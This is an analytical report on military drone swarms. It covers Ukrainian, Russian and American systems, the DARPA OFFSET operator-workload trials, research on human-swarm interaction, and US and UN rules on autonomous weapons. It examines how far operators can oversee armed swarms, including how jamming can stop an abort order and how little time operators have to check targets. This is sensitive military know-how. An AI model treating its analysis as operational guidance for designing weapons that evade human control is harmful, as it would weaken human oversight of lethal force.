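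The newest evidence is from November 2026, when the Ukrainian defence ministry announced that it was expanding "multi drone control" for delivering supplies. The system works much like Pasika, though the reports don't name the product. According to LB.ua's *Міноборони* (2026), the operator marks a zone, and the system then calculates routes for all the drones and prevents collisions. The drones take off one after another and fly without GPS. UNN's *Group control of drones has allowed the delivery of supplies* says that the operator takes manual control only in the final minutes.

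One assault battalion reportedly doubled its deliveries in a month with the system. The ministry's figure covers only one unit and one month, and it doesn't separate the effect of the software from other possible causes, such as extra drones or better weather. More elaborate collaboration between drones may not help deliveries much, since the destination is known and each drone can carry its own load.

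### Swarmer: one scout and two bombers

Swarmer, another Ukrainian company, has the best-documented case of drones dividing up an attack. It usually groups one reconnaissance drone with two drones carrying small bombs. According to To Vima, an operator gives them a zone to search and a command to engage when they find an enemy position. The reconnaissance drone maps a route for the bombers. The drones then determine among themselves which bomber will release its bombs and when, and they adapt if, for instance, one runs out of battery.

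A Ukrainian officer told the Wall Street Journal that his unit had used the software more than a hundred times. He normally flew three drones and knew of others who had flown as many as eight. Forces first used the software to lay mines, then to attack soldiers, equipment and infrastructure. His account is valuable because it does not come from the company selling the software, but the newspaper did not name him or give a success rate. The report of the largest test, with 25 drones, comes from the company itself.

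The officer needs a crew of three for three drones (a planner, an operator and a navigator) instead of nine people. This saves people in an army short of soldiers, but it is still far from one person running a large swarm.

Communication becomes harder as groups grow. At one stage, the officer said, the drones exchanged so much information that they overloaded their network. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of drones: three drones form three pairs, eight form 28, 25 form 300, and 690, the most Swarmer designed its software to handle, would form 237,705. Not every pair has to exchange messages directly, but Swarmer's head, Serhii Kupriienko, defines a swarm as a group in which every member knows everything about all the others, which is about the most demanding requirement one could set for a network. The Straits Times cites Ukrainian analysts who expect mature swarms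 of tens of drones to be two or three years away, largely because such networks are hard to scale up.

Accounts of the human role also vary. Swarmer told the Wall Street Journal that a human ultimately decides whether to pull the trigger. *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low-contact, high-autonomy drones* describes an operator who orders strikes on targets marked in the reconnaissance drone's video and can abort the mission. In this account, a person assesses each target. An operator who gives a standing command to engage whatever the drones find in a zone has much less to assess, because the decision comes before anyone has seen the target.

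The company's statements in 2026 are consistent with both. Alex Fink, one of its executives, said that either pilots attack manually or operators select targets for the drones to attack, according to blue News' *Ukraine relies on AI-controlled swarms of drones* (2026). *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) quotes Kupriienko describing a different arrangement, in which ten drones search an area for tanks or jamming equipment and strike what they find, while whoever set the task remains responsible for it. Kupriienko, who sells such software, also acknowledged that a person can intervene when a single drone goes wrong but that with a swarm "intervention becomes impossible". This is hard to reconcile with the operator's power to abort, unless he meant groups much larger than three.

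Kryzhanivska also cites a figure of more than 100,000 combat missions since April 2024. Reaching that total would take hundreds of units as active as the officer's, so it probably includes missions with a single drone. Kupriienko said in spring 2026 that cooperative autonomy was not yet widespread. Swarmer had spent the previous six or seven months bringing its software to small drones, starting with groups of ten or more FPVs.

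### The four systems compared

The table runs roughly from the weakest evidence of collaboration to the strongest.

| System | Drones in a group | What the drones tell one another | What people decide | Cooperation or collaboration | Basis of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israeli quadcopters, 2021 | A small number | Unknown | Apparently what to attack, with other weapons | Unknown; one patch per drone would require neither | Israeli statements and press reports |
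| Pasika | Small numbers | Radio signals for navigation and for keeping apart | The zones and every target | Cooperation at most; the operator divides up the work | Makers' claims and one user |
| V2U | Two to seven | Reportedly nothing by radio; they watch each other | Area, types of target and order of attack, before launch | Cooperation, with a takeover rule that imitates collaboration | Inspected wrecks; behaviour inferred from outside |
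| Swarmer | Usually three, up to eight; 25 in a test | The route, and who releases bombs when | The zone and the command to engage; accounts differ on single targets | Collaboration, on a small scale | Maker's claims and one unnamed officer |

### Whether any true swarm has fought

Bates and Quick (2025) wrote in the War on the Rocks article *Drones Aren't Swarming Yet* that they had seen no evidence of true drone swarming anywhere. They count drones as a swarm only if the drones keep agreeing on one shared picture of the situation without a central controller, a leader or a connection to headquarters. In their example, two sides, Blue and Red, have 500 drones each, but only Red has a swarm. Blue's drones fly scripted formations under one operator, and each attacks a nearby enemy. Red's drones assign one drone to each target and keep doing so when jamming cuts them off from their commanders.

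Bates runs a start-up that licenses the kind of software this definition requires, so she has a commercial interest in it, though the requirement may still be sensible. The article draws on interviews with at least a hundred experts, but its conclusions mainly concern the American defence industry, and it appeared in August 2025, a month before the Wall Street Journal revealed Swarmer's attacks.

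In Pasika's case the quarrel is purely about definition. The Straits Times counts it among "swarming systems", its makers reject the word, and neither disputes what the operator and the drones do. Other definitions shift the boundary further:

- Verbruggen (2021), in *Drone swarms*, asks for units that interact, share goals and respond to their surroundings as a collective. She found no such swarm in battle three months before Gaza, but Swarmer's three drones would probably qualify.
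- Robert Tollast of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British research institute, said the Ukrainian attacks fell short of what many would call a full swarm, which could mean hundreds of drones reacting by themselves.
- Colonel Ivan Pavlenko, Ukraine's electronic warfare chief, requires the drones to strike without an operator's involvement. By this test, any maker who keeps a person in charge of the attack has no swarm to sell.
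- For Scientific American, the threshold is that drones identify targets by themselves without continuous human steering. They could pass without exchanging a single signal.

Bates and Quick's disagreement with Swarmer is more about fact. Kupriienko's definition also rules out a leader and a single point of failure, so the two sides want nearly the same thing, but it is unclear whether the drones in combat meet that standard. In the usual group of three, a scout finds the route for two bombers. The published accounts don't describe what happens if an enemy shoots down the scout. If a bomber took over the search, the group would come close to what both sides describe. If the bombers had to turn back, the scout would be a single point of failure, which both sides exclude.

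Ukrainian officials were cautious about drone swarms in 2026. Danylo Tsvok, who directs the defence ministry's AI centre, said in May that they were "in the test phase". In July, Pavlenko said that swarm software existed but was "not combat proven yet", according to Rozouvan's *Still significant limits on UAV swarms*. RUSI's *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision* also states that nobody has used swarms on any meaningful scale in Ukraine. These statements are compatible with a unit flying three drones at a time if they refer to larger or more autonomous groups, but they are much harder to reconcile with 100,000 swarm missions.

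Russian sources make stronger claims. In April 2026, state news agency Sputnik's *Russia Develops Swarm Technology For Attack Drones* described only a test, in which one operator could control up to ten drones that shared targets. In July, TASS's *Russian AI-assisted Geran UAV swarms manage to overload Ukrainian air defenses* cited a Russian defence ministry magazine. The magazine claimed that groups of 20 to 30 Geran-2s, the Russian version of the Shahed, had been dividing the roles of scout, decoy and attacker since at least February and had overloaded Ukrainian defences by 300 to 400%. TASS does not explain what that percentage measures. Also in July, Pavlenko told Janes that Russia had not achieved swarming.

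Both sides agree that some Russian drones now carry mesh radios, which Pavlenko describes as a means of command and control. In RBC-Ukraine's *Expert reveals Russia's new 'smart' drone swarm tactics in attacks* (2026), the Ukrainian military expert Anatolii Khrapchynskyi says the drones also pass information directly to each other and can change course in flight. If one drone reported a gun team and the others turned away in response, without an operator's command, they would at least be cooperating. If they then reassigned the targets, they would be collaborating. Recordings of their radio traffic, or software recovered from a wreck, would be much better evidence of either than the number of drones that arrived.

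## How many drones one person can supervise and understand: the OFFSET trials

A person who steers a drone continuously can fly only one at a time. If the drone can carry on alone for a while, the person can use that time to direct others. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, used this idea to estimate how many robots one operator can run at once, a number they call "fan-out".

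### The fan-out formula

The estimate depends on two quantities. Neglect time, N, is how long a robot keeps working acceptably after the operator turns to something else. Interaction effort, I, is roughly the time the operator needs to deal with the robot and give it new orders. Fan-out is (N + I)/I, or N/I + 1.

Suppose a drone can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention. After dealing with the first drone, the operator has 60 seconds before it needs help again, which is enough time for four others. Fan-out is therefore 60/15 + 1 = 5, and each drone takes up a fifth of the operator's time. If the drones hover idly while they receive orders, each works for only 60 of every 75 seconds, so on average only four of the five are working.

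The formula treats interaction effort as fixed, which is too simple. Olsen and Wood point out in their 2004 paper *Fan-out* that an operator has to notice which robot needs help, recall what it was doing, work out a solution and enter the command. Noticing and recalling should take longer as the number of robots grows. If each extra drone added 2 seconds to the 15 in the example, an operator with four drones would need 21 seconds for each. Attending to three of them would take 63 seconds, longer than the fourth can be left alone.

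People also intervene before a robot needs them. Olsen and Wood first measured neglect time by leaving simulated robots to run until they got stuck, but the results were consistently too high. Videos of the sessions showed that users redirected robots early when they saw dead ends ahead, and gave them short tasks because they didn't trust them with longer ones. A designer can also raise neglect time by slowing a robot down so that it takes longer to reach an obstacle, but the robot then gets less done.

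*Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014) reports that performance in Olsen and Wood's earlier simulated searches levelled off at about eight robots. The 2014 study found no such plateau in some tasks, so eight isn't a general human limit.

### Giving orders to groups

An operator can run more drones when each order goes to a whole group. Suppose ten drones share each order, and the operator needs 30 seconds for each order instead of 15 because a group's task is harder to describe. If the group can still work alone for 60 seconds, the operator can run 60/30 + 1 = 3 groups, or 30 drones. Larger groups would raise the number of drones without adding any orders.

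One person can supervise many drones only if the drones coordinate themselves. Crandall and Cummings (2007) modelled an operator supervising robots with independent tasks, where neglecting one robot does not delay another. Drones searching an area together do affect one another, so local rules or task allocation must coordinate them in place of the operator. In the master's thesis *Human-Swarm Interaction*, Pendleton found that operator workload stayed stable as the swarm grew but depended on how the operator interacted with it.

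Group control can still take all of a person's attention. In *Human-Guided Swarms* (Barclay and Jerath, 2024), one supervisor had to continuously guide 16 simulated drones, as a single group, through narrow canyons that the swarm could not pass by itself. The supervisor moved two handheld controllers, and the software added the resulting push to each drone's flocking rules.

Drones that need individual attention are a bigger problem in large swarms. If each drone needs 15 seconds of the operator's attention every ten minutes, 30 drones take up 450 of the 600 seconds available. A hundred drones would need 1,500 seconds, which is more than two people could provide. An operator can therefore supervise a hundred drones only if few of them need individual help.

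### One commander and a hundred vehicles

DARPA tried group control on this scale in its OFFensive Swarm-Enabled Tactics programme (OFFSET), which held six field exercises at military training sites built to resemble towns. A team led by Raytheon BBN used small ground robots and quadcopters, most costing between $2,000 and $4,000. *Congestion Analysis for the DARPA OFFSET CCAST Swarm* (2023) describes how one commander ran the team's swarm through a virtual-reality headset.

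The commander saw a three-dimensional model of the town, with symbols for the vehicles and anything they had found. Before each mission, the team prepared a plan divided into phases, and the commander started each phase in turn. The commander could also order a new tactic, such as surveying a building. A central program called the dispatcher chose nearby vehicles with the right equipment, and each vehicle planned its own route. This is collaboration by central assignment, and the system depended on a mobile phone network set up at the site.

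Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023) studied two commanders at the last exercise, at Fort Campbell in November 2021. *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* answers its title question with "Yes!", and Oregon State University's *One Person Can Supervise a Swarm of 100+ Robots, Study Finds* reports the same conclusion to the public.

The figure of 100 includes simulated vehicles, which appeared in the headset alongside the real ones. On the main days of the study, a single commander had between 81 and 93 real vehicles. On 16 November one commander used 103 different vehicles, real and simulated, over a two-hour shift. The next day the same commander had more than 100 working at once, but they were all simulated, so they could not get in each other's way as real vehicles can. The largest swarm, with 140 real and 50 simulated vehicles, had two commanders.

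### What overloaded the commanders

Adams and colleagues measured workload during twelve shifts. Sensors recorded the commanders' heart rate, breathing, posture and speech, as well as the noise in the room. Every five seconds, software turned these measurements into a workload score from 0 to 100, with 60 or more counting as overload. Of 12,181 usable scores, 377 (3.1%) counted as overload. The paper gives 3.2%, apparently because it divides the number of overload scores by the number of normal ones.

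If each score counts as five seconds, the commanders were overloaded for about 31 minutes in 17 hours. The table shows how unevenly that time was spread over six of the shifts, with the two commanders labelled A and B.

| Shift in November 2021 | Commander | Vehicles | Overload scores | Share of scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11th, 15:00 | A | 26 simulated | 72 of 761 | 9.5% |
| 11th, 16:30 | B | 26 simulated | 0 of 401 | 0% |
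| 14th, 08:00 | A | Up to 93 real, plus simulated ones | 12 of 2,217 | 0.5% |
| 16th, 10:00 | B | 91 real, with 30 simulated added later | 127 of 1,648 | 7.7% |
| 17th, 12:00 | B | Up to 125 simulated, then 81 real and 30 simulated | 76 of 1,250 | 6.1% |
| 18th, 13:30 | A and B; only A measured | 140 real and 50 simulated | 0 of 1,046 | 0% |

Swarm size explains little of the overload. The highest share of overload came with only 26 vehicles. The largest swarm produced none in the commander the researchers measured, who was sharing the work. The most common causes were practical problems that forced a commander to deal with vehicles one at a time.

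On 16 November the team was demonstrating the swarm to visitors and wanted every vehicle moving at once. The vehicles blocked each other near the launch area. Normally the commander would have waited for them to clear the blockage on their own, but intervened early to keep the display going. In the 35 minutes before most of the visitors left, 16% of the scores showed overload, compared with 5% afterwards.

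The longest continuous overload, 4 minutes and 15 seconds, came the next day, when the phone network kept failing and the commander was trying to give orders to 30 simulated vehicles. Later in that shift, the commander launched real drones in strong wind, and quadcopters of one model began falling. The headset wasn't showing the vehicles' positions, and even a commander with plenty of spare attention couldn't have issued orders until the data returned. The recall order went out about six minutes after the mission plan started.

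Both commanders said that choosing individual vehicles was tiring. In some shifts, the dispatcher assigned real and simulated drones to the same task. One commander had to select only simulated ones by hand, knowing that a mistake could endanger the safety crew near the real drones. This commander also recalled working with position reports at least half a minute old and said, "We were flying blind." Conversations with teammates added to the workload, especially when a colleague switched quickly between asking for information and asking for new orders.

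The 3.1% is a rough figure. The headset left no room for an eye tracker, so the researchers filled in visual workload with an average from a model of a different task. In the five shifts where the noise meter worked, it gave valid readings for only about a fifth of the data points, and the researchers replaced the rest with random values within a plausible range. Stress probably pushed some scores up, because it raises heart rate and breathing. The commanders' own ratings averaged 33 out of 100, while the software's scores averaged 47.

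### What the OFFSET study left untested

The two commanders had helped develop the system, had worked on the project since 2017 and used the headset for three to eight hours a week. Their performance shows what experts can do with a familiar tool, but a soldier with a few weeks' training might do much worse.

They also had help from other people, who changed batteries, watched for safety hazards and ran the dispatcher. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023), another account from the programme, lists five human roles around a swarm. In that team, the "commander" set the objectives, a separate operator gave the swarm its orders, and an engineer monitored the network and the condition of the vehicles. The fact that one person can direct a hundred vehicles therefore doesn't mean that the swarm needs only one person.

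Printed markers, like the square codes on tickets, stood in for enemies, civilians and explosives. A vehicle's camera read the marker's number, and the software looked up what it represented. Some markers could disable a vehicle by radio, so the swarm lost vehicles, but nobody was trying to outwit it. The network failed by accident, whereas an enemy could jam it at the worst moment. The commanders did not have to decide whether to kill anyone.

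The markers also removed the need to tell civilians from fighters. Adams and colleagues acknowledge that real recognition software would make more errors and could increase the commander's workload. Live video might help a person check an identification, but in earlier exercises the team had found it of little use outdoors because images were poor, bandwidth was limited and contact was often lost. Vehicles inside buildings had no contact at all. A commander who sees only an enemy symbol cannot tell whether the software has mislabelled a civilian.

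The study measured workload, stress and fatigue, but it did not test whether the commanders understood the swarm correctly. A low workload score is weak evidence of understanding, because a commander could be under little strain while misunderstanding what the vehicles were doing. When the two commanders shared the swarm, even an expert on the system sometimes had to work out whether activity near the boundary between the two areas came from their own orders or their colleague's.

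### Noticing a change in the swarm

Hunt, Landowska and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Swarm Size Variability on Operator Workload*, tested how well people notice that a drone has disappeared, a basic part of comprehension. Their 34 participants, recruited online, watched seven-second clips of simulated drones in four colours flocking by Reynolds's rules. One drone vanished between two and four seconds into each clip. Participants then reported its colour and rated their mental workload from 1 to 7. Random guesses would be right about a quarter of the time.

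In the first study, 16 people watched clips of swarms of 4 to 20 drones. From one clip to the next, the swarm grew by two drones, shrank by two, or stayed the same size. These small changes made little difference to accuracy, but for the same number of drones, participants tended to report a higher workload if the previous swarm had been larger than if it had been smaller. One participant said they were relieved to see fewer drones but still found the change distracting.

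The second study used 18 people and swarms of 8 to 24 drones, with changes in swarm size of up to 16 drones. Compared with swarms of the same size that had not changed, accuracy was lower after an increase of eight or more drones and higher after a decrease of eight or more. The lasting effect on workload faded with these larger changes. Hunt and colleagues suggest adding drones in small steps and using larger changes to clear the lasting effect on workload.

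The results matter for combat because losses and reinforcements keep changing a swarm's size. When an enemy shoots down a few drones, the operator may not find the smaller swarm easier to watch. However, Hunt and colleagues point out that software could report a missing drone automatically. An operator can also name the missing drone's colour without understanding what its loss means. In the earlier example of three drones in a row, losing the middle one split the group, while losing an outer one would not have.

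Predicting what a swarm will do next is harder, because the drones react to one another in ways that make the group's behaviour difficult to work out from its rules. Measures of effort don't show whether an operator has predicted correctly. *Exploring Human Swarm Interaction Dynamics in Cyber Physical Systems*, for example, tested 20 experienced strategy gamers in nine scenarios that varied how often the robots disobeyed and how much feedback they gave. The experiment tracked brain activity, pupil size and eye movements, which can reveal strain or distraction but not whether the player knew which robots had disobeyed.

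### When a new order comes too early

The fan-out formula assumes that a robot's performance falls while the operator neglects it. A swarm may do better for a while if left alone, an effect researchers call neglect benevolence. The 2018 survey *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* explains that a swarm needs time to stabilise after one instruction before it is ready for the next. *From One to Many* (2024) warns that badly timed input can interrupt group behaviour that is still emerging.

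Suppose ten drones start 20, 40, 60 and so on up to 200 metres from a meeting point, and fly towards it at 10 metres per second. A lead drone is waiting there, and the others can follow it only if they are within 50 metres. If the operator orders the leader to leave after 5 seconds, only five drones will be close enough to follow, but after 15 seconds all ten will be.

*Human swarm interaction overview* (Kolling, 2017) says that operators can disturb most swarms this way, including those that are gathering, spreading out or foraging. It also cites work by Nagavalli and colleagues from 2014 and 2015 on stable linear systems, whose equations are among the simplest engineers use.

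Waiting can help even there, as an invented example shows. Suppose a swarm's speed in metres per second is always a tenth of its distance from its goal in metres. It is 100 metres from its current goal, and the operator wants it to stop halfway. If the operator changes the goal immediately, the swarm's speed drops from 10 to 5 metres per second, and it takes 23 seconds to come within 5 metres of the new goal. If the operator leaves the old goal in place, the swarm gets that close to the halfway point in 6 seconds, and the operator can change the goal then. If the operator waits two seconds longer, the swarm will have overshot by 5 metres.

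An operator has to know how far the swarm has got and how it will respond to benefit from waiting. The 2018 survey suggests estimating whether a swarm is ready from how long ago it received its last order, how accurately the drones are heading in the right direction and how well they are keeping together. A display could show the operator these measures.

An order to abort an attack should go out at once. Waiting for the swarm to settle might produce a tidier formation, but the drones could strike in the meantime. Each drone should also be able to carry out the order without first reaching consensus with the others. With ordinary orders, neglect benevolence is a reason to be patient, because an operator who keeps correcting a swarm may make it worse.

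### Displays, explanations and the British trials

An operator can miss a fault if the display shows only the swarm as a whole, but showing every drone can be overwhelming. Hunt and colleagues note that heat maps and other summaries can reduce workload, but operators often still want access to individual drones to find out what has gone wrong. *Designing Effective Human-Swarm Interaction Interfaces* (2025) recommends interactive displays, where clicking on part of a map changes the view. It also warns that a swarm's complexity can distract users or make them focus too narrowly on one thing.

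*Human-Friendly Control of Drones and Drone Swarms Using Natural Language*, from 2026, describes another approach, in which software turns a plain-language order into a list of tasks and tells the operator how it has interpreted the order. If the operator asks for a search of "the north side" and the software chooses the wrong side of a river, the operator can catch the mistake before take-off. But this check can't reveal that a drone has misidentified something an hour into the flight.

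*Centralized Control Architecture for Human-Supervised Mission-Critical Unmanned x Systems Swarms*, also from 2026, argues that decentralised control limits human oversight too much for dangerous missions. It recommends central control with backup command nodes, and says highly autonomous systems should give the operator their reasons and level of confidence. It ranks central control best on every measure it considers, including fault tolerance. That ranking seems too favourable given the OFFSET trials, where the swarm had a central dispatcher and a failing network left the commander unable to see or direct it. Backup nodes would help if the dispatcher broke down, but much less if jamming cut off the vehicles.

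The British Army is now testing swarms with its own operators. Dstl, the defence ministry's research laboratory, says that a company called BlueBear and a consortium called the Disruptor Group demonstrated competing systems, and that the project gave the Army a test bed of eight drones. By September 2026 the Army had completed eight weeks of experiments with the test bed and was planning more for 2026 and 2027. Brigadier Kieran Sheldon, from Army headquarters, describes true swarms as robots "commanded as collaborative groups", which is close to how this report uses the term. The intended tasks include surveillance and reconnaissance.

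In its announcement, Dstl doesn't say how many people ran the eight drones or report any results on their workload or understanding. In Olsen and Wood's simulations, in which users directed each robot separately, performance levelled off at about eight robots, so a swarm of eight is too small to show whether group control lets one person run many more drones. Eight would be enough to test comprehension. The Army could pause an exercise, ask the operator what each drone is doing and will do next, and compare the answers with the drones' records.

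## One operator releasing several armed drones: the American tests of 2026

In a test in January 2026, the US military let one operator send explosive drones at several targets at once, whereas the OFFSET commanders had sent unarmed vehicles to look for printed markers. The test was an early event in Swarm Forge, a Pentagon competition in which companies and military units try out ways of fighting with and against artificial intelligence (AI). The Pentagon announced Swarm Forge that month as part of its new AI strategy.

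### The live-fire test in Florida

On 8 January a small group of troops at Camp Blanding, Florida, launched four FPV drones towards a column of inflatable tanks. DefenseScoop's *U.S. military says it conducted the first kinetic drone swarm* (2026) reports that a lead drone guided the other three to their targets, which exploded almost together. A defence official told DefenseScoop that a single operator had commanded three armed drones through a common communication system. When asked, the official did not specify whether or how the drones had used AI.

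The drones ran Nemyx, swarm software from the American company Auterion. In its press release, Auterion (2026) states that the operator assigned the objectives and authorised the use of lethal force. The software handled navigation, formation flying and the final approach, and kept the drones out of each other's way. Auterion's chief executive, Lorenz Meier, gave a fuller account to Hambling (2026), in *Pentagon’s Mass-Drone Test Signals Near-Term Deployment*. Put together, the company's statements give this sequence:

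1. A central planning system organises the attack. Once the drones are on their way, it only monitors them.
2. The operator clicks on each of the three targets and authorises the strike.
3. The drones tell each other where they are, which target each is heading for, and that they are still working. Meier calls this last signal a "heartbeat".
4. If the others lose a drone, one of them takes over its target.
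5. If all communication fails, each drone still tries to hit its own target.

If one of three drones fails and another takes over its target, one of the three tanks is left without an attacker. Meier says the drones attack in order of priority, so presumably they would give up the least important tank. The Russian V2U reportedly follows a similar rule by watching the drone ahead, whereas Nemyx uses messages. Such a takeover would be collaboration as this report uses the term, but nobody has reported that a drone failed in Florida, so it remains a company claim.

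DefenseScoop describes a leader drone, but Meier's account doesn't mention one. It describes a program that runs on every drone and lets the group organise itself. If the other three drones needed the leader to find the tanks, losing it could have ended the attack. But the leader may only have supplied the picture the operator clicked on.

Meier also says that the operator can arm and disarm the whole swarm at will. But a command to disarm has to reach the drones, and an enemy can jam the operator's link more easily than the links between drones. Suppose a jammer, the operator and a neighbouring drone all transmit at the same power, and their signals weaken with the square of the distance. If a drone is 1 kilometre from the jammer and 10 kilometres from the operator, the operator's signal is 100 times weaker than the jamming when it arrives. The signal from a neighbour 50 metres away is 400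 times stronger than the jamming.

Meier presents this as an advantage because the drones can keep coordinating, but it is a problem for oversight. Unless a chain of drones relays the command to stop, jamming would prevent the operator from calling off the attack, and the drones would still carry it out.

### Five drones and a tank

The Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson watched a later demonstration on a farm in Maryland. According to InternetUA's *Bloomberg* (2026), a Ukrainian version of her August report, an operator launched five quadcopters over a field of young maize, and they formed a V. A working British tank from the Cold War, which Meier had bought online for just over $100,000, stood at the far end of the field.

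The operator zoomed in on the picture from the lead drone's camera and selected five patches of pixels on the tank, one for each drone. He then lifted a red plastic guard and pressed a single button. From there the drones guided themselves across the remaining 200 metres and hit the side of the tank one after another. They carried chalk in place of explosives, and one of them caught fire.

Each drone was locked on to its own patch, so if the tank had driven off, the drones would have changed course to follow it while keeping the same target. If a passing vehicle had covered the patch, the software would have had to determine whether it was still tracking the tank.

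Auterion describes a similar procedure at a military exercise, in which an operator found four light vehicles and marked them with the same kind of pixel lock. The drones then carried out a simulated attack without further input.

| Event | What the operator chose | When the drones took over | What they could then change | If they lost contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Florida test | Three inflatable tanks | After the operator authorised the strike | Routes, and which drone attacked which tank | Each would keep trying to hit its own target |
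| Tank demonstration | Five patches on one tank | When the operator pressed the button | Routes, including following a moving tank | Not reported |
| Military exercise | Four light vehicles | After the operator marked the vehicles | Routes; other changes not reported | Not reported |

In all three cases a person chose the targets before the drones attacked, and the drones worked out how to reach them. The details come from the company that sells the software, except for the defence official's outline of the Florida test and Manson's observations in Maryland.

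Meier told Bloomberg that drones with Auterion's technology had made 6,000 autonomous strikes in Ukraine. A Ukrainian military representative was unable to comment on the claim. The figure could be evidence that the final guidance works in combat, but because each drone attacked alone, it doesn't show whether drones can take over each other's targets there.

### Ten seconds for five drones

An operator may not have time to check every drone's target after pressing the button. Manson's account gives the distance, 200 metres, but not the drones' speed. At an assumed 20 metres per second, or 72 kilometres an hour, they would cover that distance in 10 seconds. If checking what one drone is about to hit takes 4 seconds, checking all five takes 20, so the operator would be halfway through the third check when the drones struck.

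To check n drones for r seconds each while they fly at speed v, the operator has to release them at least n × r × v from their targets. That is 400 metres for five drones and 1,760 metres for the 22 that Auterion was already flying by January. If the drones instead arrived one by one, the first after 10 seconds and the others at intervals of 2.5 seconds, the operator could check each one just in time, in order of arrival. But armed forces want the drones to arrive together, because this gives the defender less time to respond.

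This limit matters mainly when drones choose or change their targets after release. If a person chose the targets beforehand, that person could have studied them for minutes. The table applies the same assumptions to four cases.

| Situation | What the operator has to check | Time needed | Time left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five drones attack one tank that the operator chose | One scene | 4 seconds | 10 seconds |
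| Five drones each choose a target on release | Five targets | 20 seconds | 10 seconds |
| One drone changes its target 150 metres away | One target | 4 seconds | 7.5 seconds |
| One drone changes its target 60 metres away | One target | 4 seconds | 3 seconds |

In the first case, the operator still has to watch the tank, since a child could run up to it or its crew could climb out and surrender. But the operator can check for all five drones with one look and could stop them with one command. In the last two cases, the software also has to alert the operator to the change. Designers could prevent drones from changing targets during the last 80 metres, which they cover in 4 seconds. The actual distance would have to be longer, to allow time for the operator to react and for the command to arrive.

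With a human on the loop, the drones strike unless someone stops them, so three of the five attacks would go ahead without a completed check. With a human in the loop, those three drones would have to wait for approval or turn back. Quadcopters can hover, so the shortage of time is partly a design choice. Waiting uses battery power and exposes the drones to fire, which is one reason armed forces may want to reduce the human role.

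The 4-second figure is also an assumption. The OFFSET trials showed that delayed position reports and interruptions can make a commander's work much harder. An operator may also need longer to recognise a civilian on a poor video feed than to confirm the outline of a tank.

### Software that proposes targets

Swarm Forge's second round of trials took place at Camp Blanding from 22 to 26 June. Jamison (2026), in *DOW CDAO Selects 25 Companies for Crucible 2 Swarm Forge Initiative*, reports that the Pentagon chose 25 companies from 133 submissions to give demonstrations or observe. The Pentagon said it wanted to advance autonomy while keeping human oversight.

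The drones had to tell military vehicles from civilian ones. A defence official told Bloomberg that some drones proposed attacking white Chevrolet pickups parked outside the designated area of operations. The commanders rejected the proposals. The official thought the drones had fallen back on earlier training, in which they learned to identify white Toyota Hilux pickups in a desert.

This is good evidence that a human check can catch a serious error, at least when people have time for it. It doesn't show how reliable the check is, because the official did not say how many proposals were correct, how many wrong ones a commander accepted, or how long commanders had for each decision. The check may also work differently in combat, since commanders at a trial expect mistakes and are not under fire.

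The official described the commanders as "over the loop", meaning that the system can find and attack a target autonomously but a commander confirms the choice. The phrase does not make clear whether the drones wait for that confirmation or attack unless the commander objects, which is the difference that matters most when there are 10 seconds left. Meier said that for now a human commander always checks a target found by AI before allowing a strike, but that the technology can already do without this step. He said that whether to skip it was "a political decision".

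In November the Pentagon announced that it was moving ahead with the Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator, software for directing larger and more varied groups of uncrewed vehicles. ExecutiveGov's *DOW’s Autonomous Vehicle Orchestrator Moves Ahead* describes a program that would let one operator assign tasks to many kinds of vehicle, including some not designed to work together. The program comes out of a prize competition worth up to $100 million. Evaluators test each entry with live vehicles and assess whether it reduces the operator's workload, but the Pentagon will publish the results only when the competition ends.

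The Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit (DIU) launched the competition in January. It wants commanders to give orders in plain language that expresses "desired effects, constraints, timing, and priorities". A commander might say, "Stop military trucks on the north road until three o'clock, and stay west of the river." With such an order, the commander sets the limits in advance and leaves the software to determine which vehicles count as military trucks.

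Scout AI (2026), one of the companies chosen for the June trials, has shown a program of the same name but did not present it as a competition entry. The commander states an objective, and the program draws up a plan and waits for approval. Once the plan is approved, the program assigns tasks to the vehicles and adjusts the plan as conditions change. In the company's video, one aircraft identifies the target vehicle, and the program then redirects the others and arranges the next actions itself.

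Scout AI says that a human stays in the loop for supervision. But unless the program requires a second approval after it finds the target, the commander has approved only a description of the target, much like a Swarmer operator who gives a standing command to engage.

### What American policy requires

The main American policy on such weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. Under it, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The 2023 version sets no fixed level and does not require a person to approve each attack.

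US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further operator intervention. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has selected. In general, senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before development begins and again before the armed forces receive it. If a semi-autonomous drone loses contact, it must not select new targets.

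The attacks in Florida and Maryland were semi-autonomous by these definitions. The drones in Florida could swap target tanks among themselves, but an operator had selected every tank on the list. Meier's rule for lost contact also seems to comply with the directive, because each drone continues towards a target that a person chose. The directive evidently permits an attack that nobody can call off any longer, provided the operator's original choice was sound.

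The June trials are harder to classify. As long as a commander had to accept each proposal before an attack, a person still selected the target. Without that step, the same drones would be autonomous weapons. The directive exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they are not designed to work as autonomous weapons in any mode. Software that can complete the whole process without a person may therefore need the review even if commanders plan to keep the confirmation step switched on.

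The directive also requires weapons to complete an attack within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, and otherwise to stop or request new input. It sets no time budget, such as a minimum number of seconds for each target. Two officers could disagree about whether the level of judgement was appropriate for five drones and a 10-second flight, and the text would not settle the matter.

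### The UN talks

Governments have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts arms such as mines and blinding lasers. Its 128 parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a new rule.

GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), a draft by a group of government experts, characterises a lethal autonomous weapon as a combination of weapons and technology that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without intervention. The drones in Maryland would not meet this description, because the operator selected the tank, but a single V2U that picks its own target would. Whether drones form a swarm therefore has little to do with whether they meet the description.

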